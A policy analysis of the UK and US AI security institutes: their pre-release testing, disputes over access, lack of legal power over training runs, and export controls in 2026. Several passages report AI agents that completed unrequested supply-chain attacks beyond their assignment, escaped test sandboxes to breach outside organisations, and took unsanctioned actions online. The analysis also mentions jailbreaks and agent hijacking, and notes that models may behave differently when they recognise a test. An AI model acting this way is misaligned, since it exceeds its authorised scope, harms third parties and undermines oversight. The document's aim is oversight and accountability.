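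The version an institute tests may also differ from the one that is released, as happened when AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Ogles said that Anthropic had judged this model too dangerous to release publicly and had shared it with about 50 large companies so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The commentator thezvi noted in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that a later AISI report revealed a substantial gap between the abilities of the early version and those of the final one. AISI's first results were therefore out of date as a guide to the model that the companies received. METR, an independent organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, also had access to an early version, for what it called a limited window in March 2026. It estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled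 person at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, this time with the company's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. In a full simulation, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other organisations will install.

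These results are a good argument for having an outside tester. In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, Sol often tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure and Astra never did. Both results may be accurate, because OpenAI counted attempts on one kind of target and AISI counted completed attacks on another. Astra's higher score in the British test may therefore partly reflect greater skill. But anyone who had read only OpenAI's figures would have thought the new model was much better behaved. AISI published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out the model.

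Ministers say that testing leads to improvements. In his written answer, Narayan credited AISI with suggesting ways to reduce risks, and in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly he described working with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide use. The companies have given some specific examples. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser and other software for its user. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI separately sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards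 against biological misuse.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports a larger change. The company restructured its safeguards because government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many different harmful requests.

The companies chose which cases to publish, presumably ones that reflected well on them. The fixes still seem to have been real and sometimes very quick, but they were to software surrounding a model that already existed. A reviewer of a training plan might ask a company to drop a set of training tasks, rebuild a sandbox or leave thousands of chips idle for a month. The record contains little evidence of how a company would respond to such a request from a body it could ignore.

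### The earliest access on record

No government review of a training plan is known to have taken place. NIST lists evaluation before release, assessment after release and "other research" as the work its agreements allow. Research is a broad enough term to include looking at a plan, and officials may have seen more in private than either side has announced. But the published examples concern models and safeguards:

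| Material | Known government access |
|---|---|
| Released model | Both institutes test after release |
| Unreleased model with reduced safeguards | Frequent at CAISI, according to NIST |
| Early version of a model nearing release | AISI, with Claude Mythos Preview |
| Prototype safeguards and documents about their design | Both institutes, from Anthropic |
| Checkpoint from the middle of pretraining | No confirmed case |
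| Training plan | No known case |

Anthropic's 2025 post describes the closest thing to access during training. The company wrote that both institutes had tested its systems at various stages of model development. Some of those systems may have been checkpoints. The documents Anthropic shared explained how its safeguards worked, including their known weaknesses. A plan review would need similar candour, but Anthropic does not report sharing how it intended to train its next model.

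On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Amodei presented the delay as a decision to hold the company to a higher standard and attributed it to no particular incident. The delay was an obvious occasion for a review, since outsiders would find it useful to know what Anthropic thought was inadequate in late November and what it expects to have fixed by mid-January. At present the company decides both what is inadequate and what to fix.

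In the same announcement, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for outside evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Such evaluators could presumably read training plans, because employees do.

### When the government's own test causes harm

In July 2026, AI agents in AISI's own tests took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The institute published a post about what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had already admitted that agents had escaped its test environments and breached outside organisations (three, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

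A government tester therefore faces the same containment problem as the developer, and in some ways a harder one, because the tester may have a version of the model with its safeguards off, give it hacking tasks and try to bring out its worst behaviour. An agent in a crude imitation of the internet may recognise the test and behave differently, but if it is connected to the real internet, its mistakes can harm real people.

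Alder's reviewer would face this immediately, since its first act on site was to let a highly capable model attack its own sandbox. Before a test like that, the reviewer should meet the requirements it imposes on the company. It should have a way to stop the agents quickly, and someone with the authority to stop them should be watching. Someone outside the testing team should also check the setup. An institute would find it hard to insist on a dissent report from OpenAI while exempting its own experiments.

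The July tests are also a reason to inspect models on the developer's premises where possible. If the institute copies an unreleased model to its own computers, its network must also be secured against the model escaping or being stolen. Testing on the company's systems avoids making a copy, but the reviewer then depends on the company's equipment and records.

### The Mythos 5.1 refusal

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. According to a Financial Times report summarised by ITPro, it declined to let AISI test the model, although it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing a model before release, and British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6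 Astra the week before.

Anthropic explained briefly in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the American government to reach domestic and international partners as quickly as possible (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It gave AISI no explanation, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by Business Standard.

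A warning had come in June, when the US government temporarily stopped foreign users from accessing Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5. Then on 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

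A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, every additional organisation that holds it adds some risk of a leak before the software's owners have repaired the flaws. But the official also called this approach "our policy with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra a few weeks earlier unless American testers had already finished with that model.

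In practice, AISI lost time. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before the report. After launch, an institute can examine a model as other users do, but its findings can no longer affect the decision to launch, and the version on sale has its safeguards on.

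AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing access in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Ministers publicly played down the effect and repeated that the two countries were working closely together.

The request lasted less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, and the next day Narayan announced in London that Britain would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the restored access covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Narayan also credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers could talk to technology executives. *US reverses course on Britain's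 testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported that spokespeople for Trump and for the two companies in the original request did not immediately respond to questions.

When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was very confident that AISI could test the latest generation of models.

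Byrne's committee took up the matter on 13 October. It questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI, and then heard from AISI and senior officials, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In its 18 November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

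The government still asks AI companies to cooperate rather than requiring it. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on them to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He had spoken to Amodei two days earlier and pressed him on what Anthropic was seeing in its own research. A prime minister can arrange such a call, but it is a poor substitute for routinely giving technical staff the evidence before each run.

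The episode showed that AISI needs the company's agreement and also needs the company's home government not to object. A British review of training plans would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because American officials who worried about lending an ally a finished model for testing would worry more about the ally receiving instructions for making one.

### Does dependence on goodwill make a reviewer soft?

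An institute that relies on invitations from companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI gave outside evaluators two roles: checking companies' claims independently and acting as a "constructive partner" to developers. These roles are compatible when testers find bugs, because both sides want the bugs fixed, but they conflict when a tester thinks the company should not go ahead at all. If the institute says so, it could lose access to the next model, and its staff would then have little to offer ministers.

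AISI's conduct in 2026 suggests that its scientists could still be blunt. They published a post about unsanctioned behaviour with Mythos 5 and, on 28 September, unflattering results for Astra. The Astra results came out between the report of the White House's request and its reversal, when the institute badly needed goodwill from OpenAI. American policy is a more likely reason than the Mythos 5 post for Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1, especially since the company was restricting the model to organisations in the United States.

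However, this is fairly weak evidence of independence. Outsiders can see the criticism that AISI published, but not any warnings its staff toned down or tests they decided not to propose. The government also reacted mildly to the refusal. It might have complained more loudly about losing access to a model it considered important for national security, and its restraint makes more sense if it was trying to win the access back.

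Defenders of the voluntary system reply that companies that trust the testers will tell them things that a legal requirement would not bring out. A law can much more easily require a company to hand over a document than require an engineer to mention that the monitor seems to miss things in very long sessions, or to suggest where a tester should look first. Anthropic gave government testers details of its safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and concluded that this made the testers' attacks more effective. A company that expected testers to use its disclosures against it would probably send everything through its lawyers.

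That reply is persuasive about the value of trust but less persuasive about the need to forgo legal powers. Bank supervisors can demand documents and impose penalties, yet bankers still talk to them constantly, partly because a supervisor who understands the business is less likely to make a foolish demand. Requiring companies to provide a basic set of evidence would also protect the more open ones, because at present a developer that volunteers a weakness may face awkward questions that a secretive competitor avoids.

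Companies would also probably be less willing to submit to a plan review than to testing before release. When an institute tests a finished model, the company gets free work from specialists, some with classified knowledge, and can tell customers about the testing. A plan review would provide some of the same expertise, but it might delay the company before it has anything to sell. Careful developers might accept this, but a developer that was in a hurry or doubted its own safeguards would have more reason to decline. MPs heard that companies already apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

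### Why a plan is more secret than a model

A company can let someone test a model without revealing how it made the model. The tester sends requests and receives answers, and the company ends access when the test is over. The parameters, which a thief would need to run the model, can stay on the company's computers throughout.

A training plan contains much of what a company has learned about making models. It may specify the mixture of data, the order of the training stages, a new design that saves computing power, or the tasks that make a mediocre model good at programming. Much of this can fit in a few pages or in a reader's memory, and the company cannot take it back once someone has read it. Suppose a developer has spent $200 million on small experiments and found a method that cuts the cost of training by a third. A rival that learned the method could get the same saving without paying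 for the experiments that failed.

Timing makes the problem worse, because a plan describes a product that may be a year away, which gives rivals time to copy it or prepare a response. Secrecy about a finished model's abilities is valuable for only weeks or months, since customers and competitors can study the model once it goes on sale. If the company has public shareholders, its plan may also be inside information. Anthropic completed a stock market listing on 19 November 2026 that raised $81 billion, and eleven days later announced the six-week delay. An official who knew about the delay in advance could have traded on it.

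Theft is probably a greater danger than ordinary disclosure rules. Freedom of information laws in both countries exempt trade secrets, and American federal employees can be prosecuted for revealing them. But Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. An institute that collected plans from five of these companies would be a more attractive target than any one of them.

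Companies may also worry about where officials worked before and will work next. The institutes recruit people who understand frontier training, and many of them come from frontier developers or will be offered jobs by them. Collin Burns, a former director of CAISI, had worked at Anthropic and was pushed out after four days, according to Axios. OpenAI would have reason to question showing its next training plan to a recent employee of its closest competitor.

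AI researchers already take a good deal of knowledge with them when they move between companies, and California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid such moves. Letting a few officials read training plans, under threat of prosecution for disclosing them, would add to that leakage, though perhaps not by much. A cooling-off period before those officials could join a developer would reduce the risk. Officials could also read the plans in a locked room at the company and keep no copy.

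An institute could also ask for less information. To inspect containment, a reviewer needs the network layout, the list of tools, the monitors' test results and access to the starting model. None of these would teach a competitor much about training, though the network layout would help an attacker and so still needs protection. The most valuable secrets are mostly in the evidence for the capability forecast, such as the scaling experiments and the data mixture, and that forecast is the part of the review that nobody can yet do reliably. A company could reasonably begin by sharing the containment half of its plan. But a reviewer who never saw the model's design would have no chance to object to it, as experts later did to Astra's.

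## Does the law give the UK or US institute any power over a training run?

Neither AISI nor CAISI has any legal power over a training run. A body that reviewed plans would want at least four powers: to be told of a planned run, to demand documents about it, to impose conditions on it and to stop it. Both institutes can ask a company for any of these things, but the company can refuse. The nearest American precedents come from other offices. In 2024 the Commerce Department's export bureau required companies to report planned training, and in June 2026 an order from the department led Anthropic to switch off two finished models. The British government promised legislation in 2024 but has not introduced a bill.

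| Power | AISI | CAISI | Elsewhere in the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be told of a planned run | No | No | The export bureau, by a compulsory survey in 2024 |
| To demand documents | No | No | The export bureau, under the same law |
| To impose conditions | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees | Commerce limited who could use two finished models in June 2026 |
| To stop the run | No | No | No known case |

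### The American rule on planned runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Secretary to make companies report "ongoing or planned" training of "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks, such as evading human control through deception, that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies also had to report who held the models' parameters, how they protected them, and the results of tests designed to bring out dangerous behaviour.

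The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what industry can do. The president had delegated this authority to the Commerce Department. Commerce passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, rather than to NIST, the part of the department that houses the institute.

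The bureau first sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified, on 26 January 2024. The American government has therefore already compelled AI developers to describe training they had not yet begun. In September 2024 the bureau proposed replacing the one-off survey with regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024).

A company would have had to notify the bureau if it was conducting, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also have had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and sufficiently fast connections between its machines. At that maximum speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for a run in less than 12 days. (Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which the bureau intended to handle in a separate survey.)

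Notifications were due quarterly, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The first one could be short, but the bureau would then send questions about the training, its security and the results of safety tests. The company had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify anything unclear. A company with nothing further to report still had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

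This schedule would have given the government plenty of notice of some runs and none of others. A company that decided in March to start a run on 1 September would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April, four and a half months ahead. But if it decided on 20 April to start a six-week run on 1 May, its next notification would not have been due until 15 July, a month after the run ended. The rule also set no deadline for the bureau to send its questions and did not require the company to wait for them before starting.

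The threshold would also have excluded many runs. The bureau thought that at most 15 companies exceeded it, and perhaps none, since it was higher than the compute used to train nearly every model then in use. It would not have covered Alder's reinforcement learning run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model, at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The bureau defined training broadly enough to include reinforcement learning, but it counted each run separately, so developers could still have avoided the threshold by using many smaller runs.

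Even so, the bureau expected the rule to take only about 5,000 hours of work a year across all the companies. Divided among 15 companies, that is roughly 330 hours each, which would cost very little compared with a frontier run. The Act also barred officials from publishing the companies' answers unless the president decided that keeping them secret would harm national defence. That would have partly addressed the companies' worries about secrecy, although it would not have protected a government computer from hackers.

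The proposal covered only the first two of the four powers. The bureau could ask about a planned run but had no authority under the rule to attach conditions or refuse permission. Its legal argument was that defence manufacturers would soon build these models into aircraft and signals equipment, so the government needed to know which models were coming, how reliable they were and how well their owners protected them. That is a reasonable argument for asking questions, but a much weaker one for forbidding a company to train a model that the armed forces might never use.

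The Act's power to inspect premises is more useful to a reviewer of training plans, because checking containment, which is half of the review, requires visiting the site. The proposed rule, however, asked only for written answers. It is uncertain whether inspectors could have tried to break out of a sandbox as well as look at it, since trying to break out is testing rather than inspection in the usual sense.

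President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security never finalized its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule is still listed as a proposal on which comments closed in October 2024, and there is no public sign that the bureau formally withdrew it. Without the order, the bureau has no instruction to finish it. Congress has to renew most of the Defense Production Act from time to time, and a later president could issue a similar order only if the relevant part remains in force.

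### What the June 2026 order covers

Trump addressed frontier models again in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had been due to sign a stronger version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

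The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Several departments design classified tests and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, then consults other officials and decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it has, it is a "covered frontier model". Its developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

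The order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and stay within its terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the review may be too short to find the risks. It identifies two other likely gaps: major developers could decline to take part, or officials could define the covered models too narrowly.

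CAISI has no decision to make in this process. The order does not mention it, and lists the director of NIST only among the officials whom the lead departments must consult. The NSA both chooses the standard and judges whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside the agencies could catch a mistake. It suggests that government-funded research centres that take no money from AI developers should do the technical assessment, while officials keep the final decision. A similar separation would make sense for training plans, because a reviewer's forecast of a model's capabilities could easily be wrong.

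Only a few words of the order concern training. Developers may ask the government to determine whether models "under development" are covered, so a company could presumably submit a checkpoint before training ends. But officials can test only a model they can run, and the tests measure only cyber skills. They would not show that a planned run was likely to produce a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that take part to face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. That would bring officials closer to reviewing a training plan than any agreement announced so far, but only with the company's consent.

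In August, officials finished the voluntary framework that the order called for. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers any stage of training. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. Since the list covers development as well as release, the order cannot be used to require permission for a training run or a product launch.

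A related presidential memorandum of 5 June may be more useful for inspecting containment. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI technology, possibly through joint testing. A government team that tests a data centre's defences against foreign spies would learn some of what it needs to know about whether a model could get out. But the arrangement concerns security in general and does not make any training run conditional on the results.

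The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) argues that the order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutional machinery. That seems right, because once an agency has a secret test, a threshold and staff with the clearances to apply it, Congress could make the process compulsory fairly quickly. MeriTalk describes a bill from November 2026 that would do so for deployment. Reviewing training plans would still require different skills, because an agency that is good at scoring finished models may not know how to judge a safety case.

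In October, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The government would learn from such reports about a failure like the attack on Hugging Face after it happened. The companies have also promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Those promises come from the September accord that Trump called morally binding, and none of them requires a company to notify the government before it starts a run.

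### The export restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after Trump signed an order that authorised no licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence. The two actions are legally compatible because section 3(c) of the order limits only what officials may do under that section, not their powers under other laws.

In a letter dated 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times. The restrictions covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality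 at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The immediate cause appears to have been a jailbreak. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The facts remain disputed. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that at least one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. It also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised that concern with it.

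On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a security review. The episode lasted 18 days. Two commercial models became unavailable worldwide within hours of a letter, a much greater effect than any institute has achieved by asking.

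The legal basis was shakier than the result suggests. Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the export bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

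Mayer Brown's lawyers found three features of the letter unusual:

- The department had previously treated a model's parameters or source code as something it could control, but never the model itself.
- The letter treated using a model over the internet as an export. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.
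- The second power is tied to specific countries, yet the licence requirement applied to every foreign person in the world.

Congress was also considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, partly because it believed the government had exceeded its authority. The restrictions were gone by the end of June and there is no known ruling in the government's favour, so the precedent is weaker than it looked while the models were offline.

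Export law could disrupt a training run, but only through its rules on foreign nationals. Giving them controlled technology inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", and Anthropic's researchers include foreign nationals. If a developer suddenly had to keep those researchers away from an unfinished model, it might have to halt the run, whether or not its sandbox was secure. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that, on a broad reading of the letter, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could need licences. A run that only American staff carried out on American computers would involve no export. A reviewer could hardly rely on this power to stop a badly contained run, because it depends on the engineers' nationality.

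The same law may matter more to AISI than to CAISI. Its definition of technology includes information needed to develop or produce something, which describes a training plan better than it describes a chatbot. If Commerce decided to control such information, an American company would need a licence to send a plan to AISI in London.

The export bureau has some power over training outside the country, through the supply of chips. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This may prevent some companies from training large models. However, the bureau considers who the customer is and where its parent company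 is based, not whether the proposed run is safe. The rule also does not affect how OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model in the United States.

CAISI had very little influence over the June decisions, even though it belongs to the department that made them. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that the centre's head was briefed on what the model could do. The evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision, which emerged from a struggle between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also played only a minor part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

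### The British bill that has not arrived

No Act of Parliament gives AISI powers. Ministers can create a team inside a department and let it ask companies questions without new legislation, but they need an Act to compel a company to answer or to forbid it from doing something lawful. The nearest existing law is probably the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block certain acquisitions of AI companies and technology. A company that trains its own model on its own data usually makes no acquisition that ministers could block.

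The Labour Party's manifesto of June 2024 promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won the election, the government said in the King's Speech of 17 July, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it intended to place requirements on those companies, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that November that he would legislate within the next year. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

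Neither happened. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the new Trump administration, and in June 2025 that they had postponed it again in favour of a more comprehensive one. On 7 September 2026 the government's *Artificial intelligence update* listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The Commons business committee also called for legislation in November, more than two years after the King's Speech.

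Kyle's version of the bill would mainly have turned existing promises into duties, and companies could have complied fully without showing anyone a training plan. It would have made it harder for Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, at least if Parliament had attached a penalty for refusing. The human rights committee wants a single regulator, but that might be a different organisation from AISI, in which case the people who understand frontier training would still be advising someone else.

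The location of the computers also limits what Britain can do. Most leading developers are based in the United States and do much of their training there. Parliament could require developers to disclose their training plans as a condition of selling a model in Britain, and it could directly regulate a run in a British data centre. A British order to halt a run in Texas would be much harder to enforce, particularly if the American government objected, as it did in September even to the testing of models. Google DeepMind would be the obvious company to start with, because its headquarters are in London.

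### Can an adviser without powers shape the decision?

The experts in the American pathogen review had no formal power either, but none of the four projects they examined went ahead as first proposed. So perhaps it is enough for an AI institute to be competent and have someone important who will listen to it.

AISI is the better candidate. Transformer reports that AISI contributes to regulators' work and partners with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6 and the Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is only weak evidence on its own, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately or in classified form. CAISI had also earlier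 found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI acknowledged.

The analogy's weakness is that the British government has no power over a training run. In the pathogen review, the experts advised an agency that could refuse to fund the work. If AISI's staff thought a run was dangerous, Leung, as the prime minister's adviser, could tell him within the hour. The prime minister could then telephone the company, but he could not order it to stop.

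CAISI has almost the opposite problem. In June its parent department was willing to act against a company in a way no British minister could, and the centre had tested the model, yet other people's opinions seem to have counted for more. Its staff may have been more useful afterwards. The centre's head held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials on the Monday after the letter, and the restrictions began to ease within two weeks. But Transformer attributes the reopening to pressure from the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, which had been renamed again by then, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could give them more influence or simply less independence.

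A more persuasive argument for advice without powers is that companies respond to the threat of power. On 26 June, two weeks after Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The company complied without an order, and ignoring the request would have been reckless after what had happened to Anthropic. If companies would also show officials a training plan when asked, the missing statute might not matter much.

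The first difficulty with relying on this is that nobody outside government knows what standard a company has to meet. Hoefer points out that when policy develops through individual enforcement actions, each one becomes a precedent, and together they can start to work like a rule that nobody wrote down or opened to comment. A developer preparing a safety case needs to know in advance what will count as enough evidence, and a letter that gave no reasons is a poor guide to that.

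Second, the administration has so far applied its pressure to finished products. It delayed the launch of GPT-5.6, but weeks later it apparently left OpenAI to decide when to restart its largest reinforcement learning run.

An adviser can gain some leverage by publishing its findings. AISI published its unflattering results for Astra, so OpenAI's customers and MPs could judge them. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, and the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Training plans are far more secret than test results, but an institute could agree with companies to publish one sentence after each review, stating whether it had advised against the run and whether the company had gone ahead. A company would think harder about ignoring the institute's advice if the public would find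 out, but it might also refuse to submit its next plan.

For this reason, the first of the four powers matters even to a body that will only advise. An institute cannot object to a run it hasn't heard of. The 2024 rule would have required notice from every company above its threshold, even those on poor terms with the officials asking.

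## What changed when the institutes were renamed in 2025?

The renamings gave neither institute new powers, but they changed which dangers each was supposed to look for. The change in Britain was fairly small. Ministers told AISI to leave bias to other teams and do more about crime, and it continued to study whether models might escape human control. The American change went further. CAISI kept testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, but the Commerce Department left the word "safety" out of CAISI's new tasks and asked it to oppose foreign regulation of American technology.

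### AISI before and after

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the original institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its first tests would probably cover four subjects:

- dual-use capabilities, which could help someone commit cybercrime, make a biological or chemical weapon, or spread disinformation on a large scale
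- societal impacts, such as psychological harm, manipulation, biased answers and damage to democracy
- the safety and security of AI systems, including how well their safeguards withstand attack
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene

Under loss of control, the department added that testers might track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, which could lead to very fast progress.

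After almost eight months of operation, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had 23 technical researchers and that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining to lead its work on societal impacts.

Some of the research DSIT proposed in 2023 dealt with matters close to those in a training plan. The institute might develop techniques to analyse training data for bias, or ways to give more people a say in core development decisions. But DSIT also said the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

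Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, and the institute would assess risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

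Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. They were largely right about weapons and cyberattacks, but not about bias, which the 2023 document had listed as a subject for testing.

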